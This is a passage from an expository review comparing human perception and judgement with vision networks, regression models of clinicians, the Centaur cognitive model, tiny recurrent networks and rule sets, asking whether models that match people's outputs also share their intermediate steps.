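The arrangement matters because the same parts can make different objects. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and an arc on top makes a pail. Biederman compared geons to the about 44 speech sounds that make up all English words. Thirty-six geons give 1,296 ordered pairs, before counting the ways two parts can join. Colour and texture are usually secondary in the theory, except for things like sand and water that have no fixed shape.

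A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Support for Biederman's recognition-by-components theory*, illustrates some of the evidence. An aeroplane made of nine parts is still recognisable from four of them, or even two. People could also recognise drawings with pieces of the lines missing, but only if the joins between parts survived.

A second account describes vision as a hierarchy. Early stages detect edges, later ones combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last ones combine parts into a car. Researchers often describe convolutional neural networks, the kind used for the digits, in the same way. Brain scans seem to support the comparison. According to *High-Level Visual Encoding Model Framework with Hierarchical Ventral Stream-Optimized Neural Networks*, a network's lower layers predict activity in early visual areas better than its higher layers do, and the reverse is true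 for later visual areas.

This correspondence may mean less than it seems to. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on scans of the first four visual areas and found that a network could predict the activity without learning a hierarchy. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, researchers fed recorded brain activity into different layers of a trained network. Even activity from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, worked best when fed into a late layer. Researchers can't check a classifier against human vision step by step if vision scientists can't agree on the order of the human steps.

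### What people can report of their own vision

Even if a theory of human vision were settled, people would be unable to observe most of its steps through introspection. They can report some of what Biederman describes. Shown an unfamiliar object, they almost unanimously divide it in the same places and call the parts "a block" or "a cylinder". But nobody recognising a cup notices detecting that two edges are parallel, or searching memory for an arc on a cylinder. The evidence for those stages comes from experiments with briefly shown pictures.

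A classifier could copy a person's vision exactly and still be opaque to that person. Its early values would correspond to something in the person's brain, but the person would have no more access to that than to the classifier's values.

Researchers can't directly compare the steps people and networks use to classify an image, so they experiment by changing the image in a controlled way and seeing whether both respond alike.

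### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. The resulting 1,280 images, 80 for each of 16 categories, included one of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise to interrupt further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants were told there was no right answer, and the instructions did not mention shape or texture.

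People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that named either the shape or the texture. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figures were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the correct label. This network chose the shape in 81% of such answers. Since the architecture was the same, the original network's preference for texture must have come largely from its training data.

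In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the test measures what networks rely on. They point out that the borrowed texture also filled the background, and that the icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape. They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

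People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images. This also counts slightly against recognition-by-components, because shuffling destroys the arrangement of the parts. But people had only 16 answers to choose from, so one recognisable fragment may be enough to identify the object.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the score because a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also made cleaner images in which people could recognise both cues more reliably. On these images, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is essentially no preference. The 2018 result still shows a real difference in how people and networks responded to those images, but it is weaker evidence about what networks use in ordinary photographs.

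### Where newer models stand

Networks can now match people on the original test. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained a ResNet-50 on images that started out blurred, low in contrast and faint in colour, imitating how human sight develops from birth to age 25. Depending on the training images, the most shape-oriented version chose shape 90% to 94% of the time. But it recognised only 36% of abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes, which people find easily. That was still the best result of any model compared, including GPT-4o (15%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21%).

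An even simpler method, blurring the test images without retraining the model, works as well. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, using an OpenCLIP model trained to match images with captions.

| Observer | Shape choices | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
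| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than expected from their accuracy alone. It is calculated as κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each get 20 of 100 images wrong. By chance they would share four errors and agree on 68 images. If they share ten errors, they agree on 80 images, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. The blurred OpenCLIP model has roughly this κ, while two people with the same number of errors would share about eleven of them.

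A model that never fails has no errors to share, so its κ with any person is zero. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible consistency with people on this benchmark is 0.674, and that a model can reach it only at an accuracy of about 0.67. Low agreement may therefore reflect a gap in accuracy as well as a difference in method. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement in earlier studies to such gaps.

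Some 2026 models are more accurate than people and make similar errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, and four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched people's errors about as closely as people matched one another's. The other 30 matched them less closely, with a median of 78% of the human level. Doing well on silhouettes was also a weak predictor of doing well on other tasks, such as choosing the odd colour out of three.

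Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that no model agreed with people on distorted photographs nearly as much as people agreed with each other, although vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. The two studies used different images and models, and 80 silhouettes is a small sample, so parity with people on silhouettes may not extend to other images.

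Resistance to attack, which the digit researchers linked to human-like features, doesn't guarantee that a model categorizes images as people do either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a test of four attack-resistant models on images generated to target them. The models agreed with people about half the time, the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers. This held even for images that all ten participants put in the same category.

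### Whether matching responses show a shared mechanism

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that much of the evidence for neural networks as models of human vision is of the wrong kind. They list three findings used to support these models: networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model, and they best predict people's errors and brain activity. None of these findings shows that a network and a brain produce their responses in the same way. For example, an elephant's shape and skin nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network that used only the skin could predict the answers of a person who used only the shape. Bowers and colleagues therefore want models to explain experiments in which researchers vary one factor at a time to test a hypothesis.

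The published replies mostly dispute what should follow from this. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, treat networks as a way of writing down many hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network doesn't count against the rest. DiCarlo and Yamins (2023), in *Let's move forward*, hold that understanding vision scientifically requires both models that can take actual images as input and a common way to evaluate them. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss known facts about perception, but would switch to tasks that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions.

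Two replies disagree about whether networks are becoming more like human vision. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) points to newer networks that prefer shape and make more human-like errors, whereas *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks grow larger and more accurate. Later results partly support both. Shape preference has reached the human level, but most of the models that outperform people on silhouettes still make different errors from people.

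In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) accept that networks will play an important part in modelling vision, but still hold that models should aim at explanation rather than prediction.

Bowers and colleagues are right on the narrower point about inference, and the image generator Imagen is a good example. It had the most human-like scores of its time, and other researchers speculated that this was because it had learned to generate images, which would suggest that human vision might work in a similar way. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the images for OpenCLIP in the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35, higher than Imagen's, even though OpenCLIP does not generate images. The best amount of blur also roughly matched the detail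 that human eyes and early visual processing lose when an image appears for a fifth of a second. This may therefore be a real step match, but people are unaware of the filter it matches, and it makes nothing else in the network easier to understand.

### Predicting where a feature will fire

Researchers can directly test whether people can understand a feature. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where a feature would respond in an image they hadn't seen. The features came from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The aim is for each feature to stand for one thing.

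The clicking task described earlier comes from the longer version of this research, by Colin and colleagues. Before clicking, each participant saw a synthetic image that strongly activated the feature, nine natural images that did the same, and maps of where the feature was active in them. The score depends on how the activation at the clicked point ranks within the new image, adjusted so that a click on a point of average activation scores 50. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th scores 75. For each model, the researchers used the three features that mattered most in classifying each of 559 images, so the test covered features that affect the output.

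| Model | Training | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. This may be because ViT-B learned from categories that people had chosen, which would make its features more likely to match human categories.

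Colin and colleagues also compared the scores with several measures of how closely models resemble people. Using the same regions of an image as people do had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.14). Agreement with people's fine judgements of similarity, such as how alike two butterfly species are, didn't predict it either, with correlations of −0.41 and 0.20 on two data sets. Agreement with coarse judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, predicted it better, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.71. The best predictor, at 0.91, was how tightly a feature's responses were concentrated in one part of the image, which doesn't measure resemblance to people.

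With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the 0.71 is not. The small sample also limits the finding that interpretability is unrelated to performance. Interpretability had a correlation of −0.48 with classification accuracy, which is not significant but does not rule out a real trade-off.

The coarse result makes sense, if it holds up. People already have a word for a feature that groups animals with animals, and the word helps them guess where the feature will fire, but matching how people see fine detail gives them no such word. Sharing people's errors helps in a different way, because users can then expect errors on images they find hard themselves. But in the example with 20 errors each, ten of the model's errors are on images the person got right, and someone would have to examine the model's own steps to find out what went wrong.

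## Formulas and networks that predict human judgements

Psychologists can choose judgement tasks whose entire input can be listed. For example, a clinician who diagnoses a patient from a personality-test profile works from about a dozen numbers. A researcher can fit a formula to the clinician's answers and see exactly how the formula turns the numbers into a diagnosis. Such formulas are much easier to read than an image classifier, but it is harder to tell whether they contain the steps the clinician actually took.

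### Two formulas for the same judge

Hoffman (1960) described the basic method in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. A judge rates many people from the same set of cues, such as test scores, and a regression finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues closest to those ratings. The regression is fitted to the judge's ratings rather than the correct answers, so it models the judge. Its interpretable step is the contribution of each cue, which is the cue's value times its weight.

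A weighted sum can fit a judge's ratings very well. One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated them again several days later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.876 (1 would be perfect agreement). The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.948 with the judge's ratings.

Hoffman warned that even a perfect fit would not show how the judge thinks. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two positive scores. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two are always equal for positive scores. The formulas use different steps, but the ratings can't show which, if either, the judge follows. Hoffman called such models paramorphic, a term borrowed from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures. A paramorphic model matches the judge's outputs,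 but its steps may or may not match the judge's. Hoffman didn't consider this a defect, since a model can be scientifically useful without resembling anything inside the judge.

The weights can be hard to interpret. In one of Hoffman's examples, the first cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings, the second has none, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566, so a cue uncorrelated with the ratings gets a large negative weight. Hoffman therefore preferred relative weights, which multiply each regression weight by the cue's correlation with the ratings and scale the results to sum to 1, giving weights of 1 and 0 in this example.

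But a judge who did use the second cue could produce the same numbers. Suppose an admissions tutor rates applicants by their school marks, minus an allowance for how generous each school's marking is. If the allowance is just large enough, the ratings will not correlate with generosity. Generosity will then have a relative weight of zero, even though the tutor considered it for every applicant.

### Models that beat the clinicians

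Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their own ratings. The psychologists saw the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. The profiles came from the MMPI, a long questionnaire scored on scales such as paranoia. Each psychologist rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings by weighting the scores on 11 test scales. The table shows how well the ratings and the formulas' outputs correlated with the actual diagnoses.

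| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weights, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

The model was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases, though the differences were small, ranging from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.01. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients' profiles and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. This is surprising because the clinicians believed that diagnosis from this test depended on patterns across several scales, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

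The lens model helps explain the result. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception, observed that people can't see a thing such as a patient's illness directly. They see cues that are only partly reliable and bring them together in a judgement, much as a lens focuses scattered rays. Later psychologists turned this into an equation by fitting one weighted sum of the cues to the truth and another to the judge:

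rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the judge's accuracy, Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the truth, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive if the judge uses valid information that a weighted sum does not capture.

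Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.43. The model of the judge applies the same weights with perfect consistency, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Boredom, fatigue and distraction lower the judge's accuracy by making the judge rate the same profile differently on different days.

For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Replacing this clinician with the model gained about 0.07 from consistency and lost about 0.05 of valid judgement that the weighted sum doesn't capture, so the model was more accurate. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians cancelled out much of their inconsistency. A model of the average therefore had less to gain, and it was slightly less accurate than the average itself.

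An earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, shows even more clearly that a model can be more accurate than the person it imitates while using the wrong steps. A person learned to judge figures that differed in size, shape and colour. The experimenters set the correct answers with a rule that combined the three features and was deliberately not a weighted sum. After training, the person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, while a weighted sum fitted to the person's answers correlated 0.89 with the correct ones.

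### Equal weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who worked with Goldberg's group in Oregon, showed that the exact weights often hardly matter. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported that random weights with only their signs fixed in advance had an average accuracy of 0.30 on the same 861 profiles. Equal weights reached 0.34, while the models fitted to the clinicians' judgements averaged 0.31.

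This happens because cues are usually correlated. Suppose two cues correlate at 0.5, and one judge gives the first cue twice the weight of the second while another weights them equally. Their ratings will correlate at 0.98. If the judges were as inconsistent as Goldberg's clinicians, it would take many cases to tell them apart. Dawes's finding is therefore encouraging for predicting accurately with a simple formula, but it is a reason for caution when inferring a judge's priorities from the fitted weights.

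### Asking people how they decide

Researchers can also ask judges how much weight they give each cue. Hoffman had judges divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then compared the points with the formula's relative weights. One judge's points agreed closely with the weights. Another's differed noticeably on three of the nine cues, even though the formula fitted that judge's ratings almost perfectly.

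Another of Hoffman's examples is a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained the method at length. The psychologist said, for instance, that some scales mattered only in pairs, and only when both scores were extreme. Hoffman turned this explanation into a formula that multiplied the paired scores and gave extra weight to extreme ones. The formula correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of both pairs. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

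These comparisons are weak evidence against the judges. Hoffman offered them as illustrations from a handful of people, and relative weights can miss a cue that a judge uses, as with the admissions tutor. The plain sum did slightly better, but that doesn't show that the psychologist was adding, since a weighted sum also imitated Yntema and Torgerson's participant well.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know what influenced people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe one in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of shoppers and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when asked directly. In other experiments, outside observers guessed much the same reasons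 as participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about what affects choices, without observing their own thought processes.

Smith and Miller (1978) objected that each participant in such experiments usually sees only one arrangement. A shopper can't know what the other shoppers did or what would have happened had the stockings been in a different order, so failing to report an effect of position doesn't prove a lack of insight. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the reliability of a report depends on when and how researchers ask for it. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to fairly well, but people who explain a decision afterwards have to reconstruct it.

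Ericsson and Simon's objection narrows Nisbett and Wilson's claim, but the claim still applies to clinicians' stated weights. A clinician who divides 100 points among nine cues is summarising dozens of past judgements, and may never have thought in percentages.

### Watching people decide

Process tracing records what people do while making a decision. Kleinmuntz, for example, had an expert think aloud while sorting students' MMPI profiles, then turned the recordings into rules for a computer. Other researchers use an information board, which hides each cue until the participant uncovers it. This shows which cues people look at and in what order, but not how they combine them.

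The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have proposed simple heuristics that are meant to describe the steps people take as well as the answers they reach, so the order of the steps matters. The best known is take-the-best, for choosing between two options. A person looks at the most reliable cue first. If it favours one option, the person chooses that option and ignores the remaining cues. Otherwise, the person moves on to the next cue. Each look at a cue and the decision to stop are interpretable steps.

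Choices alone cannot establish that someone is using take-the-best. Suppose a formula gives four yes-or-no cues weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The last three weights total 0.875, so they can never outweigh the first, and the formula always gives the same choice as take-the-best. Such a formula is paramorphic in Hoffman's sense. The two should look different on an information board, because a person using take-the-best can often stop after one cue, while a person adding up all four has to uncover them all.

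Such evidence can also count against a heuristic. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) tested the priority heuristic, a similar rule for choosing between gambles by comparing them on one feature at a time. Participants often looked back and forth between an outcome and its probability within the same gamble, which the rule does not predict.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) later applied the same approach, predicting people from their own answers, on a much larger scale. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what participants in psychology experiments will choose. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text to create a data set, Psych-101, with more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants. They then added parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original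 model, and trained these parameters on Psych-101. The training counted only errors in predicting people's responses.

They compared Centaur with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A typical model of choices between options with uncertain rewards keeps a value V for each option and updates it to V + α(r − V), where r is the reward received and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.5, an option valued at 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.25 after no reward. Each step has a plain meaning, because V is the reward the participant expected, r − V is the participant's surprise, and α(r − V) is the adjustment.

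Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than these models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56%.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular place where the participant may find a reward. Psych-101 included a version with spaceships, and the new version replaced them with magic carpets. Another experiment added a third option to a familiar two-option task. Centaur's error there was 0.42, while the cognitive model's was 0.98, only slightly better than guessing among three options.

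Part of the advantage over the cognitive models may come from how those models were fitted. The researchers fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, but psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

### Prediction without explanation

Centaur can predict a choice without any readable account of how a person made it. Its inputs and output probabilities are easy to read, but Binz and colleagues largely left the study of its internal representations for future work. The critics therefore ask what we can learn about people from its accuracy.

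Some of Centaur's accuracy comes from patterns that have little to do with the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from dependencies between successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur did best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and when they changed the instructions to say always to answer J. It still beat the cognitive models on two when they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices.

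Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions. The false instruction is poor evidence for this, because the rest of the text showed participants giving other answers, and a good predictor should ignore an instruction that participants evidently were not following. The result with only past choices is stronger evidence, since no task was left to understand. But Centaur did better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it does use some information about the task.

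Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. Suppose the better of two options changes halfway through a hundred trials, and a participant switches once, a few trials later. A model that always predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice gets 98 of the 99 predictions after the first trial right. It misses only the switch, which is what the experiment was designed to study, and it would never switch if it made the choices itself.

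Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate its own sequence of choices in a task like this. In some runs it kept choosing the same option after the rewards reversed, and Llama came closer than Centaur to the behaviour of the simulated learner they used as the standard. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data. Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations on a task that tests how people trade off exploring against collecting rewards. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar extent. On the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not change its behaviour with the number of choices left. The two teams measured exploration differently, which may explain the disagreement.

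Other critics argue that even perfect imitation would not be enough. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms and rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but they expect that Centaur could learn to predict such data as readily as real data. Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur predicted people in economic games much better than it predicted an artificial agent with matched statistics (64% against 35% correct). But Centaur had been trained on human data, and Orr and colleagues are concerned with what the same method could learn from any data.

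In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur lacks even basic human limits. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. They had earlier made a similar argument about networks as models of vision.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance an "ascription fallacy". They found that other language models could predict people about as well as Centaur did when given a description of the two-step task, without being trained on it. Binz and colleagues also reported that training made Centaur's internal values better predictors of brain activity, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high agreement with brain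 activity in models without that training.

The critics are right that none of this shows that the model's intermediate steps match the steps in human thinking. Centaur does not yet provide a theory of the mind, as Binz agreed in an interview with The New York Times (2025), but it can help researchers find one.

### From Centaur back to a formula

In a case study, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a readable model. Participants chose between two products. Each of four experts, who differed in reliability, had given each product a yes-or-no rating. Given the data, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This hypothesis fitted the choices better than the earlier models did but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure that combines poor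 fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better).

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the proposed rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the either-or rule with a weighted average of equal weighting and take-the-best brought the score to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. The new model has only a few parts, and a person can read all of them.

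The table applies the formulas to an invented example of such a choice. Only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. In the last row, take-the-best has 80% of the weight and equal weighting has 20%.

| Strategy | Weights on the four experts | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum in the original study | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | B |
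| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.375 | A |
| Mixture | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | A |

Binz and colleagues take their result to mean that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted sum. But if the model averages the two scores before converting them into a choice, as in the table, the mixture is itself a weighted sum with different weights. The data may rule out the weights in the first row, but they can't show whether people blend two heuristics or weigh the experts 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Hoffman's warning applies here too, and an information board might be a better way to settle the question.

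### Networks small enough to draw

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used recurrent networks small enough to interpret. A recurrent network carries numbers over from one trial to the next, so it can keep track of past choices and rewards. Their networks often had only one to four units, each carrying one number. They trained a separate network on each animal's or person's choices in six tasks where the subject learns which option brings rewards.

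With one unit and two options, a single number describes the network's state. Ji-An and colleagues express it as L, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first option, so L is zero when both options are equally likely. After each trial, L changes by an amount that depends on its current value, the option chosen and whether a reward followed. Plotting the change against L gives four curves, one for each combination of choice and reward.

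Anyone can use such a chart to work out the next prediction. Suppose L is 0.8, which means the subject has a 69% chance of choosing the first option. The subject chooses it and gets nothing, and the curve for that case shows a change of −0.3. L falls to 0.5, and the chance falls to 62%. The interpretable step is this change in preference after one trial. Nobody needs to know what any of the network's dozens of parameters means. In Lipton's terms, the chart makes the network simulatable, although its parameters are not decomposable.

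The charts also show which kind of strategy a subject's behaviour resembles. Some classical models learn the value of each option from its rewards, like the formula with α. Others estimate which option is currently better, and count a failure of one option as a success for the other. In the chart for one monkey, unrewarded choices pushed the preference towards indifference, as the first kind of model predicts. The chart also had curves where the classical model had straight lines, so the monkey's learning rate seemed to depend on how strong its preference already was.

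In a two-unit network, Ji-An and colleagues found that when a monkey's choice went unrewarded, the value of that choice drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero, as is usually assumed. When they added this drift to a classical model, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because a specific mechanism found in the network improved a separate model. It still doesn't show that anything in the monkey's brain corresponds to the network's two units.

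The small networks predicted the animals' choices better than over 30 classical models and variants. Two units worked best for the monkeys, and four worked best for mice in a harder task. Adding more units did not reliably help, which suggests that the animals' behaviour in these simple tasks depended on only a few quantities.

Across three tasks with about 900 to 2,000 human participants each, networks with 5 to 20 units fitted best. Networks with two to four units, which are easier to draw, predicted people less accurately but still beat classical models that tracked the same number of quantities. For networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues summarised the dynamics with a regression, which only approximates what the network does.

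The small networks also needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the classical models, but the human participants had done only 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained each person's small network to imitate its predictions. This makes it harder to tell how much of a small network reflects the individual rather than the other participants.

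### Programs as theories

Another way to get readable models is to search for short computer programs. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate programs, and kept those that gave higher probabilities to the choices people and animals had made. For each of three species doing a reward-learning task, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models. A related method, GeCCo, gives a language model a description of the task and has it write cognitive models directly.

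The interpretable step here is a line of code, such as one that updates a value after a reward. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) calls models written as code "inherently interpretable" but instead trains a language model to produce theories of behaviour in words. Code has the advantage that a researcher can run it and check that it makes the predictions it is supposed to explain, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its answer.

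But code is not automatically understandable. A program could be as long as the million-row table, and a short one could still combine its variables in ways nobody can follow. The variable names also need checking. Renaming a variable called "habit" would leave every prediction unchanged, so the program's accuracy is no evidence that the name is right. Changing the variable's value by hand, as with the two-test model, would test the name better, though it would test only the program and not the person.

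Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents DataDIVER, which discovers computational models automatically to reduce the human effort needed to extract ideas from flexible models. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* adds evaluation steps that human modellers usually carry out, and applies them to two reward-learning tasks and a memory task. These checks can reject a program that fits well for implausible reasons, but they cannot separate two plausible programs that always make the same predictions. To do that, researchers still need evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as where people look or how long they take.

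## Rule sets and small formulas tested on people

Researchers often call rule sets and short formulas interpretable because of how they look. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, question the common assumption that simpler rule sets are easier to interpret. Giving people a model and seeing what they can do with it tests interpretability more directly.

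### Prescriptions for aliens

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. In the clinical version, the rules matched an alien's symptoms to drugs. In the recipe version, they matched its mood and surroundings to food. The experiment used aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Both versions had the same logic, but a mistake could be fatal in the clinical version and only unpleasant in the recipe version.

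In three tasks, participants used the rules to work out the recommendation for a particular alien (simulation), checked whether a suggested drug or meal agreed with the rules (verification), and decided whether changing one symptom would make a right suggestion wrong, or a wrong one right (counterfactual).

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367 for the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, either because the logic was too hard or because they were rushing to collect the $3 fee. The results therefore come from people who were already comfortable with simple logic.

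The table shows how much each kind of complexity slowed correct answers. An intermediate concept here is a condition that appears in several rules, such as "dizzy, or both hoarse and pale".

| Change to the rule set | Range tested | Extra seconds, clinical | Extra seconds, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 2 to 10 rules | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2 or 5 terms | 2.4 | 1.6 |
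| One more intermediate concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 6.0 | 5.9 |
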